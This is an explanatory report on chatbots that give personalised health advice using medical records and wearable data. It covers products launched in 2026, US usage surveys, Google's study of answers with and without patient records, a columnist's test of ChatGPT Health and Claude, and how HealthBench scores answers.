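# Personalised health advice from AI chatbots: accuracy, privacy and the limits of consumer advice

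## What personalised health advice from a chatbot is, and who uses it

Personalised health advice from a chatbot is an answer to a health question that takes into account facts about the person asking, such as age, illnesses, medicines, earlier test results or readings from a watch. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. People have asked them health questions since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2026 several large American companies began letting users connect their medical records.

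Suppose a 58-year-old woman looks at a new blood test on her clinic's website and sees that her LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, is 130 mg/dL. She types the number into a chatbot and asks whether it is bad. From that number alone, the chatbot can give only a general answer. It can say that 130 is at the bottom of the range that US laboratories usually label "borderline high", that diet and exercise help, and that some people need medicine.

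Suppose the chatbot also has her record, which lists type 2 diabetes, a prescription for a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) and a result of 85 from last spring. Doctors generally want LDL lower in people with diabetes, and a rise of 45 points in someone on a statin could mean that she has stopped taking the tablets or that something else has pushed the number up. A useful chatbot would ask her about this and suggest that she ring the clinic instead of waiting for her next yearly check. It would also allow for the record being wrong, since her doctor may have taken her off the statin months ago and nobody updated the list. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns users about this kind of error in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

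In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Google researchers Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemini 3.0 Flash about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. They compared its answers with and without the real, anonymised record of a woman who had persistent tachycardia, weight loss and chronic tiredness. Without the record, the model explained the term, listed possible causes from stress to heart disease, and suggested reviewing her medical history. With the record, it noted that her fast heartbeat was persistent and might be a clue to her other symptoms. The general answer was not wrong, and Sayres and colleagues accept that it would serve many people well enough, but it would have done little for this woman.

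In the second case, the model had her personal health record, which is a person's own collected medical data, made up of conditions, medicines, test results and clinicians' notes. Context is a wider term for everything the model has available when it answers, including the question, the earlier conversation and any personal data added to them. People can type in the relevant facts themselves, but Sayres and colleagues point out that they may not know to mention the most relevant one.

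Many health questions are about how urgently someone needs care. Doctors and nurses call this decision triage, and the options range from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Undertriage is advising less urgent care than the case needs. For example, a chatbot might suggest an appointment next week to someone who describes crushing chest pain, and that mistake can kill. Overtriage is advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending someone with a common cold to an emergency department. It wastes money and a night's sleep, and makes other patients wait longer.

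Researchers often measure such mistakes with vignettes, short written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right answer. A vignette usually gives the model all the important facts in a clear order, which a worried person may not do. Researchers can also compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. One that comes up often is HealthBench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), physicians wrote its criteria for scoring each answer, which include clarity and whether the answer sends the person to a doctor when it should.

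### Search engines and symptom checkers

People looked up symptoms long before chatbots existed. A search engine takes a few words and returns a list of pages, and the reader must choose among them and work out which parts apply to her. With a symptom checker, the user answers fixed questions (where the pain is, how long she has had it, whether she has a fever) and gets some possible causes and a level of urgency. The fixed questions make the tool predictable, but she can't enter a fact that none of them covers.

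A chatbot lets people ask a health question in their own words, gives one written answer instead of a list of pages, and lets them reply. It can also take in a laboratory report or years of records. When Amazon launched its health assistant, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) said this use of existing medical data distinguished it from standard symptom checkers. But the same question can get a different answer on another day, and users no longer see the pages that disagree with each other.

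Chatbots are also no longer clearly separate from search engines. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, so people may be getting AI health information without looking for it, as the American health policy organisation KFF (2026) notes.

### The products

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to a small group of early users, with a waiting list for everyone else. It was a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. But people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. For example, someone planning dinner wants the chatbot to remember a food allergy, but doesn't think of this as a medical consultation. So when OpenAI opened the feature to US adults on 23 July, on free and paid accounts, it let ChatGPT draw on connected data in any conversation, by default after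 asking permission.

The July version ran on the web and on Apple's mobile devices. In November OpenAI extended it to more platforms, including Mac and Android (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026). Accounts differ on what was new for Android users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, cites OpenAI's release notes of 19 November and says the feature arrived on Android for the first time, with a link to Health Connect, Google's system for sharing data between health apps. But Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT could soon turn your Android health data into something you can actually use*, wrote on 2 November that Android users already had the feature and lacked only a link to Google's health data. By December, Android users in the US could connect such data.

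Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed OpenAI within days, launching its health features on 11 January, according to Fortune (2026). US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans could connect Claude to their health records and laboratory results, and could use test versions of links to Apple Health and Health Connect.

Amazon first offered its assistant, Health AI, in January to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics. On 10 March it added the assistant to its shopping site and app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Scales Health AI Assistant to All US Customers*. Besides answering questions, Health AI can do tasks such as connecting a member to a clinician or helping to manage medicines. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon's advantage was that it already owned clinics and a pharmacy.

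Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health on 12 March, as reported in The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026). By August it was available as a preview to adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the US. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, users can ask about symptoms, test results or what kind of care to look for, and can choose to add health records and data from wearables.

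Google approached personalised health advice through fitness. Its Gemini-based Health Coach left its trial phase on 19 May and was offered first to owners of Fitbit and Pixel watches, as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. The coach is available globally, but users can sync medical records only in the US. In China, Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, had launched its own health assistant in 2025.

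OpenAI and Microsoft both state that their products are not meant to diagnose or treat. This wording has legal weight, but people still ask the products about symptoms.

### How many people use them

OpenAI reported the largest figure, saying in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Its January figure, 230 million, came from an analysis of anonymised conversations. Both are the company's own counts of its users, and they include people asking about diet and exercise as well as people asking about tumours. Microsoft's products receive more than 50 million health questions a day, according to a March report in Fortune (2026), but that figure counts questions rather than people.

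Estimates of the share of a population that uses chatbots for health advice come from surveys. KFF polled US adults in late winter 2026 and ran another poll in May (KFF, 2026). Pew Research Center, another American survey organisation, asked about chatbots in October 2025. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports Pew's newer survey from June. HealthDay (2026) covered a West Health-Gallup survey.

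| Survey | Dates | US adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | Gets health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health-Gallup, in HealthDay | October–December 2025 | More than 5,500 | Uses AI tools or chatbots for physical or mental health information | One in four |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
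| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information and advice at least once a month | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, for Pew | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight listed health reasons | 34% |

The last column is not a reliable measure of growth because Pew asked different questions in October and June. In October, it asked people to judge how often they get health information from chatbots. In June, it asked about eight specific reasons and counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for at least one of them. Going through the list probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. Some of the rise from 22% to 34% may be real, but it is impossible to tell how much from these two figures.

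KFF's May poll is better evidence of a trend, because KFF had asked about monthly use before. The share was 17% in June 2024 and 29% two years later. But the 29% is slightly hard to reconcile with KFF's winter poll, in which 32% had used AI for health at all in the past year. The May figure excludes people who answered that they use it "occasionally" (questionnaire in KFF, 2026), so one would expect the share for the whole year to be well above 29%. Sampling error of three points either way, a few months of growth, or the different wording could explain part of the discrepancy.

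The surveys agree more closely on what people ask about. In KFF's winter poll, 19% of all adults had used AI to explain medical tests, laboratory results or diagnoses, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem. Kikuchi and colleagues found 20% for understanding laboratory results and 15% for deciding whether to see a doctor. So roughly one American adult in six or seven has used a chatbot for something close to triage.

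Most of these people may not be getting personalised advice in the full sense. In KFF's winter poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. That group makes up 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. KFF finished polling on 2 March, when ChatGPT Health was still open only to a small group, Amazon's assistant only to One Medical members, and Copilot Health to nobody, so most of the 13% must have uploaded files or pasted in text by hand. None of these surveys measured how many people have since connected a whole record, and the number could be much larger or quite small.

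Among people in the June survey who use chatbots for health, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

### Who they are and what brings them

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over, although older people tend to have more medicines and test results to ask about. Use was also higher among college graduates (44%) than among people with no more than a high school education (23%), and higher among upper-income than lower-income adults (48% against 28%). KFF's May poll found smaller differences, with about three in ten people using AI for health at least monthly across income and education groups. Better-off people may be more likely to have tried it, while regular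 use is spread more evenly, but comparing two surveys with different questions cannot confirm this.

People most often turn to chatbots for health advice because they want a quick answer. In KFF's winter poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason. The poll also found that 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health topics in private. For 28%, a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider, as the woman with the cholesterol result had.

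Cost and access are less common reasons for using chatbots, but they matter a great deal to some groups. Of all users, 19% said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. This lack of access was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 27% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% were unable to pay. For someone who cannot pay, the realistic alternative to the chatbot may be no advice at all, so a mediocre answer may be more useful to them than to someone who can see a doctor.

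The percentages depend on which group they cover. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 28% of US adults use chatbots to get health information quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) reports 55% for the same item, evidently because it asked only people who already use chatbots. All five surveys are American, and the financial reasons for using chatbots may not apply in countries where seeing a doctor is free.

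Several things have to go right for the advice to help the woman with the cholesterol result. Her data have to reach the model, and the model has to produce a sound answer from them, which is less likely if half of her record is missing. During the conversation, she may misread the reply or fail to mention the tablets she missed. A sound answer won't help her if she misunderstands it. She then has to decide whether to ring the clinic. The company also keeps some of what she shared, under whatever rules apply there.

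## How personal health data reach the model, and what they change

The woman with the cholesterol result can type her data into the chatbot. She might write, "I'm 58, I have type 2 diabetes, I take a statin, and my LDL went from 85 to 130," which gives the model most of what it needs. She could also photograph the laboratory report or upload it as a file. Everything she adds becomes part of the context, and she controls what goes in.

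Connecting her medical record saves her much of that work. In ChatGPT she finds her clinic, signs in to her account there and agrees to share the record. When ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026, the company b.well fetched the data. According to b.well (2026), its network reaches more than 2.2 million health care providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. The network uses FHIR, a standard that lets one program request records from many different hospital systems, so OpenAI did not have to build a separate link to each hospital.

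Medical records are messy. One medicine may appear under several brand names, and the most important fact may be in the free text of a doctor's note. b.well (2025) describes a 13-step process that cleans and reconciles the data, puts them into standard terms and summarises them. The process also reduces the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, which the company claims cuts the cost of running the model by up to ten times. Shortening a record usually leaves information out, but neither of the company's announcements gives a rate of omissions or errors.

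Once the data have arrived, the user can check and correct them. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, she can mark a medicine as no longer current or add a parent's illness to her family history, either in a menu or by telling ChatGPT. If her doctor took her off the statin and she marks the change, only her ChatGPT profile is updated, and the clinic's own list stays wrong until somebody there fixes it.

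Data from a watch or ring usually reach ChatGPT through the phone. The device's app sends readings to Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone, where ChatGPT reads the categories that the user has chosen. OpenAI warns that scores calculated by the device's maker may not transfer, so someone worried about a poor sleep score in her ring's app may find that ChatGPT has her hours of sleep but not the score.

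Chatbots can also store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, a feature called memory. If the woman once mentioned that statins gave her muscle pain, the chatbot could add this to the context when she asks about her cholesterol months later. ChatGPT can create memories from conversations about health, but not directly from synced records. In the January version, these memories stayed inside the separate health space. ChatGPT can now use them in other conversations, unless the user sets up a project with its own memory.

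Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe one such memory, which they built at Google for an assistant in the Fitbit app. It stores a shortened version of what the person said, so that "I love bananas" and "Wow, bananas are awesome!" both become "Likes bananas". If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system generally keeps the newer one, and it filters out memories that have passed a reasonable expiry date. But statements about health often have conditions attached. If someone says she is skipping her statin until her muscles stop hurting, the system could store only that she doesn't take statins.

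### Choosing what the model sees

In the records that Sayres and colleagues used, the clinicians' notes averaged 12,921 words per patient, and the longest set had 77,151, about the length of a novel. Current models can process that much text, but doing so costs more and makes them more likely to pick out the wrong fact. Software therefore often selects some of the data before the model answers.

OpenAI has published little about how ChatGPT makes this selection. Its help page states only that ChatGPT may use connected data when they are relevant and the user's settings allow it. By default, ChatGPT no longer asks each time before using the data. Users can make ChatGPT more likely to use them by typing "@Health" in a message.

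b.well describes one common method, which is to search the notes by meaning. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the user's question and retrieves the passages that lie closest to it. A question about a racing heart can then find a note that only uses the word "tachycardia". If the search misses a passage, the model answers as if the passage did not exist.

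Winslow and colleagues give a fuller account of how wearable data are used. Suppose a user asks whether she has been sleeping worse this month. One part of the Fitbit system works out that it needs to compare her average sleep measurements for this month with those from an earlier period. Another part fetches the readings and does the calculation. A filter picks out useful memories and can link her question to a memory that she watches television late at night, although the two have no words in common. The language model then receives the results and writes the explanation.

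Google tried an early version of this system, without the memory, on Fitbit subscribers in the US between October 2024 and February 2025. About 13,300 people used it. They liked graphs and comparisons over time, but many complained that the answers were obvious or repeated what the app already showed. Many also said they did not know what to ask.

The Fitbit system leaves the calculation to ordinary software because a language model's own arithmetic is less reliable. When a model reads a table of step counts as text and states an average, it predicts likely text rather than adding up the column, so the result can look right but be slightly wrong. Such errors become more likely as the table grows. It is safer for the model to write a short program that calculates the average, run it, and explain the result.

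Google researchers tested this approach with an early system called PHIA. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights Using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model makes a plan, writes code or searches the web, reads the result and then decides what to do next. The researchers tested PHIA on 4,000 questions with definite answers, such as what a person's average deep sleep was over the past 14 days, and it got more than 84% right. An answer of 2.53 counted as wrong if the true figure was 2.54. The model can still give a wrong answer when its arithmetic is exact, for example by writing a program that averages the wrong two weeks.

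The data came from four artificial users, which the researchers modelled on 30,000 real ones, with realistic gaps for days when nobody wore the watch. The models of 2024 were also much worse at writing code than those of 2026. But *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, a 2026 journal article about a later Google system, still describes language models' reasoning about long series of numbers as unreliable.

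Running code can also help with privacy. Merrill and colleagues point out that the program works on the full table, while the model receives only the result, such as an average or a trend. The raw readings are still on the computer that runs the program, so the benefit is small if that computer belongs to the chatbot company.

### Google's study of real records

Sayres and colleagues tested how much the answers improve when the model has a person's record. They collected 2,257 questions, of which about 880 were web searches, about 520 came from templates based on how people use Gemini, and about 850 came from patients' phone calls to their clinics. They paired these with 1,945 de-identified records from nine US health systems. Each phone question was paired with the record of the patient who had called. For the web searches, a language model judged whether someone with that record could plausibly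 have asked the question.

Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question in three ways: from the question alone, with a basic summary of the person's age, sex, race, conditions and medicines, and with the full clinical notes. The summaries averaged 269 words.

Clinicians then rated the answers to 95 of the questions using a scheme called SHARP, which stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Winslow and colleagues had developed it for the Fitbit assistant. Raters answer set questions and choose from fixed options:

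- For safety, they assume that the user believes the answer and acts on it, and then judge how serious the harm could be and how likely it is.
- For helpfulness, they choose one of five levels, from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". They also judge whether the answer gives clear next steps and whether it would motivate the person.
- For accuracy, they look for factual errors and check the answer against medical consensus.
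- For relevance, they judge whether the answer covers everything the person asked.
- For personalisation, they judge whether it uses her data correctly and in a suitable tone.

Sayres and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from -1 to 1. If the five levels of helpfulness are evenly spaced, 0 means "moderately helpful" and 0.5 means "very helpful". Higher scores are better in every row of this table, including the rows on harm.

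| Clinicians' average rating, 95 questions | No record | Basic summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall helpfulness | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Clear next steps | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Motivation | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Overall harm | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with medical consensus | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With the summary, the typical answer's rating rose from a little above "moderately helpful" to about "very helpful", and the full notes did no better. Sayres and colleagues report no significant differences in the clinicians' ratings of safety and accuracy. However, their detailed results show that the clinicians thought harm less likely with the full notes than with no record (p = 0.034), a difference that only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The general answers already scored well on safety and accuracy,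 which left little room for improvement.

The comparison probably favours the answers that used a record. The clinicians had the whole record whichever answer they were rating, so they could see what a general answer had missed. This makes sense for judging how well an answer serves that patient, but Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that general answers might have scored higher with raters who did not know the record. The model also received a detailed prompt with the record, telling it to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider other diagnoses, whereas without a record it received only the question. When the researchers added similar instructions to the version without a record, its answers improved only modestly, so the prompt is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

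All the authors did this work at Google, which makes Gemini and sells a health coach based on it. They published many of the model's errors, which counts in their favour, but an independent team should repeat the study because it would have more reason to look for weaknesses.

An automated rater, a language model with a marking guide, scored the answers to all 2,257 questions. Its average helpfulness scores were 0.17 with no record, 0.92 with the summary and 0.95 with the full notes. These scores deserve less weight than the clinicians' ratings. Under the marking guide, any answer that was safe but entirely generic was to get a low score, so the answers without a record were almost bound to do badly. On the 95 questions the clinicians also rated, the automated rater gave the full-notes answers 0.95, nearly double the clinicians' 0.49.

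### What the record added

The patient in the tachycardia example was a 16-year-old girl. Without her record, the model defined tachycardia as a resting heart rate above 100 beats per minute and explained that a fast heart has less time to fill between beats. It warned that some types raise the risk of blood clots, stroke or heart failure. It listed fever, an overactive thyroid, anaemia and caffeine among the possible causes, and suggested an EKG, which records the heart's electrical activity.

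With her full notes, the model linked her fast heartbeat to her other symptoms and also cited her pulse of 105 at a recent visit and her loss of about six pounds over several years. It explained that her doctor had ordered tests for possible causes such as an overactive thyroid, which could cause both the fast heartbeat and the weight loss, and a shortage of red blood cells, which would make her heart beat faster. It also explained that her EKG showed a normal rhythm at a faster speed than usual. It then gave the doctor's plan to check her heart rate again in three months and possibly send her to a heart specialist, and advised her to contact the clinic sooner if she had chest pain or fainted.

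A clinician rated the general answer "slightly helpful" and the personalised one "extremely helpful". Much of the improvement came from the teenager's doctor, who had already considered the thyroid and ordered the test. The model put this into plain language, which may be exactly what she needs if she left the appointment confused. But explaining a doctor's findings is easier than noticing something the doctor missed, and the example is no evidence that the model can do that.

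In another example, a woman asked how to stop feeling dizzy. Her record showed that she was 13 weeks pregnant with a threatened miscarriage, which usually means she has had some bleeding. The general answer suggested sitting down and drinking water, and listed several emergency signs, but not bleeding. A clinician pointed out that dizziness from blood loss would need immediate care. With the basic summary, the model told her to contact her obstetrician or go to an emergency room if the bleeding suddenly increased or she felt faint. The short summary was enough to add the missing warning, but she could also have prompted it herself by mentioning the pregnancy and the bleeding.

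### What went wrong with the records

Sayres and colleagues also examined how well the model handled the records and found that the most common errors concerned time. The model sometimes treated medicines that the patient had stopped taking as current, or relied on old test results when the record contained newer ones. When one patient asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, the model linked it to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August, though the patient would have finished the antibiotics long before. The automated rater flagged time errors in 2.79% of answers with the summary and 5.74% of answers with the full notes. The rate was probably higher with the full notes because they contain more old facts to confuse with new ones.

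Some answers contained confabulations, which are false statements presented as fact. When a user asked about her mammogram, the model invented results if it had only the summary, but correctly told her that the results were missing if it had the full notes. The automated rater found statements with no basis in the record in roughly 2% to 3% of answers, including a relative's illnesses attributed to the patient. In one case, the model read the dose and the number of daily doses correctly but multiplied them wrongly, so the daily total it gave was too high.

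A record can also narrow the answer too much. One question was how to treat skin redness, and the person's health summary suggested hand dermatitis, an allergic reaction or lymphoedema (swelling from poor fluid drainage). The model discussed only these three causes. Clinicians considered the answer potentially harmful because redness has many other causes and the model did not explicitly tell the person to see a doctor. Someone with a new infection could have treated it with a cream for an old rash.

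In other cases, the model found the right facts but did not connect them. A woman with symptoms of bronchitis had a history of blood clots and was taking a combined contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of clots. The model mentioned both as reasons for her to see someone in person, but did not point out that the pill itself might be dangerous for her.

Sayres and colleagues then used their automated rater to check each answer, and added a step that revised the answer if the rater found a problem. On answers with full notes, this cut timing errors from 162 to 4 and unfounded facts from 57 to 23. But the same rater also marked the revised answers, so these figures would not include any errors it tends to miss. We don't know whether clinicians would see the same improvement.

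### A reporter's decade of watch data

The Google study did not test data from wearables. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested his own in January 2026 and described the results in a column that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. He gave ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked for simple scores for his heart health and longevity. It gave him an F. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question several times, the grade ranged from F to B. Claude gave him a C at first, then grades between C and B- when he asked again.

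Fowler's own doctor told him he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who generally favours using AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

One problem was that ChatGPT gave too much weight to uncertain measurements. It based much of the bad grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen that the body can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that the estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement. Fowler also noticed that his recorded resting heart rate changed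 sharply whenever he got a new watch, presumably because of the watch and not his heart.

ChatGPT had better evidence because Fowler's connected records included his blood pressure and cholesterol, but it did not always use his recent blood tests. It also lost track of his age and sex between conversations. Fowler's doctor decided to check his lipoprotein(a), a blood particle linked to heart disease, which neither chatbot had suggested measuring.

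OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make answers more stable before the wider launch. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots and that Claude could give only general context for health data, not a personalised clinical analysis. Both companies said their products were not meant for clinical assessments. Fowler replied that the chatbots should then have declined to grade him, just as they declined to estimate when he might die.

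According to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026), the columnist asked for a grade from A to F for the past decade, with component scores and an overall evaluation of his longevity. Doctors have no such scale, so a chatbot that agrees to give a grade has to make up its own marking scheme. It may make up a different one next time, which could account for much of the swing in grades. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well the chatbots interpret a specific measurement, but better evidence that they would answer a question they had no sound way to answer. It also covers one man and early versions of both products, and OpenAI had changed both its product and its models by July.

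Fowler had more success with narrower requests. He liked using ChatGPT to plot his data and to ask how his activity had changed after he had children. Software can do both tasks by calculation, without a judgement about what makes a heart healthy.

### Systems built for wearable data

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system designed to handle the broader questions. It divides the work among three agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. A data science agent analyses the readings, a domain expert agent interprets them using medical knowledge and the user's record, and a health coach agent discusses goals and obstacles with the user. A coordinating program selects which agents respond. If a user asks what her biggest sleep problem is, the system might calculate that she gets little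 deep sleep, explain why that matters, and ask about her bedtime routine before giving advice.

The researchers based the design on 1,370 real questions from Google Search, Gemini and a Fitbit forum, and on a survey of 555 people who had tried a Fitbit prototype. They then ran ten evaluations, which took about 1,100 hours and produced more than 7,000 ratings. In the largest, 20 ordinary users rated three versions of the system on 50 test profiles. Five health coaches rated the same profiles separately. In another evaluation, five physicians judged how well the system interpreted wearable readings and laboratory results for 30 profiles. Heydari and colleagues report that each specialised agent did better than the system they compared it with. But these evaluations measured the quality of analyses and conversations, so they don't show whether the system helps people sleep better.

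Topol told Fowler that a sound analysis of long-term body data would need a dedicated model that allowed for noise in the readings and linked them to people's later health. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes a step in this direction, a Google model called SensorFM that learns from sensor readings rather than text. It turns a person's readings into estimates, such as a score for disturbed sleep. A language model receives these estimates and averages from the watch, and explains them. Clinicians graded the explanations on context, personalisation, justification, relevance and possible harm.

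The printed example of such a prompt lists average sleep stages that add up to more than seven hours a night, but gives an average sleep duration of 4.25 minutes. The second figure may cover only naps, or it may include many days without data as zeros. A person would probably ask what it meant. A language model that took it literally could tell a healthy sleeper that she hardly sleeps. Running code would not prevent this mistake, because the average may be correct for the column it came from.

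A smaller model could run on a person's own device, so they would have less need to send their sleep data to a company. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) presents one with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), which is small enough to make this realistic. Medical students rated its advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety, 4.74 for readability and 4.06 for overall quality. The safety score is impressive for such a small model, though ordinary sleep advice, such as going to bed at a regular time, rarely carries much risk.

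Even accurate readings do not show which advice will work for a particular person. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, argue that models trained on large populations learn how people tend to respond, which is often a poor guide to how one individual will respond. They cite schizophrenia research in which models predicted treatment outcomes fairly well within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in other trials of the same treatments.

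Their alternative is for the person to experiment on herself, in what researchers call an N-of-1 trial. Someone who suspects that afternoon coffee ruins her sleep could drink it in some weeks, avoid it in others, and compare how she slept. The chatbot would suggest what to test and the watch would record the result. This takes patience and would be useless for deciding what to do about chest pain. It suits lasting problems, when the effects of the change being tested appear and fade quickly.

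### How much of the record to share

Konigorski and colleagues see a conflict between personalisation, which calls for as much personal data as possible, and privacy, which calls for sharing as little as possible. The Google study suggests that the conflict is milder than it sounds for many everyday questions. Clinicians saw no added benefit from the full notes over a basic summary about one-fiftieth of their average length. A person can write down her age, conditions and medicines in a few minutes. Years of clinical notes may also cover an earlier depression, a past pregnancy or trouble paying the rent, and the company that receives them may keep them for some time.

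With only 95 questions, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the full notes, and the automated rater did find a small one across the whole set. The researchers also produced each summary from the complete record, so it was probably more accurate than what most people would write from memory. Someone with eight chronic conditions, about the average in this study, could easily leave one out and might do better to copy the list from their clinic's website.

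The full notes also matter more for some questions than for others. The 16-year-old's summary listed her fast heartbeat, weight loss and tiredness, but explaining her doctor's plan required the notes from her visit. The summary was also where the model invented the mammogram results. In cases like these, it makes sense to add the one document the question is about. The woman with the cholesterol result could give her age, her diabetes, her current medicines and both LDL values, and say whether she has missed any tablets, which her clinic's notes may not mention.

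## How accurate the answers are when models are tested alone

The simplest way to test a chatbot's medical knowledge is to give the model a complete, clearly written question and check the answer. No patient takes part, so nobody forgets a symptom or misreads the reply. People often get worse results when they use the same models themselves, but a model that fails this easier test is unlikely to help them.

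Many of these tests use questions from medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient and lists a few possible diagnoses or next steps, and the model picks one. Marking is quick and leaves little room for dispute. But MedQA, a well-known set of these questions, can no longer be used to tell the best models apart. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on it. Exam questions are also easier than real ones because one of the listed options is always right, whereas a woman asking a chatbot about her cholesterol result has no such list to give it.

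Researchers can instead let the model answer freely and have doctors rate the result. A doctor will notice when an answer is accurate but leaves out the advice to go to hospital. However, reading answers takes time, so these studies are usually small. In Google's study of real records, clinicians rated the answers to only 95 questions. Doctors also disagree, and their ratings depend heavily on whether researchers ask about accuracy, safety or helpfulness.

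Rubric scoring is a compromise between the two. Doctors write a list of criteria for each question in advance, and a person or a language model checks which ones the answer meets. Once the lists exist, testing another model takes little extra work.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, HealthBench, uses rubrics to score answers on a large scale. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer, and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. An answer gains up to 10 points if it meets a criterion that describes something good, and loses points if the criterion describes something harmful.

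Suppose someone writes that she has a sudden, terrible headache and asks what to do. The doctors might have written three criteria:

- The answer tells her to get emergency care (+8).
- It lists other warning signs, such as a stiff neck or weakness on one side (+5).
- It assures her that this is a migraine (-6).

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. An answer that sends her to the emergency department but also assures her that it is a migraine meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 8 - 6 = 2 points out of a possible 8 + 5 = 13, or 15%. Without the remark about migraine, it would score 8 out of 13, or 62%.

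A model's overall result is an average of such scores, so a result of 58% does not mean that 58% of its answers were right. A safe, correct answer can lose many points for being incomplete, and a dangerous answer can still earn points for its good parts.

A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each answer meets. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The marking therefore seems reliable, but it covers only what is in the criteria. An answer that invents a drug interaction may lose no points if the doctors who wrote the criteria did not think of that interaction.

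Long answers have an advantage too, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length, deducting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). On HealthBench Professional, a newer test, the deduction is 1.47 points for every 500 extra characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over, so the adjustment lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

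On the original HealthBench, recent progress looks small. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that the remaining differences may reflect quirks in the criteria and marking more than the quality of the answers. Astra's score also varied widely between versions of the test, from 36.6 on one limited to the hardest conversations to 95.5 on one limited to criteria that several doctors had agreed on.

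### HealthBench Professional and the newest scores

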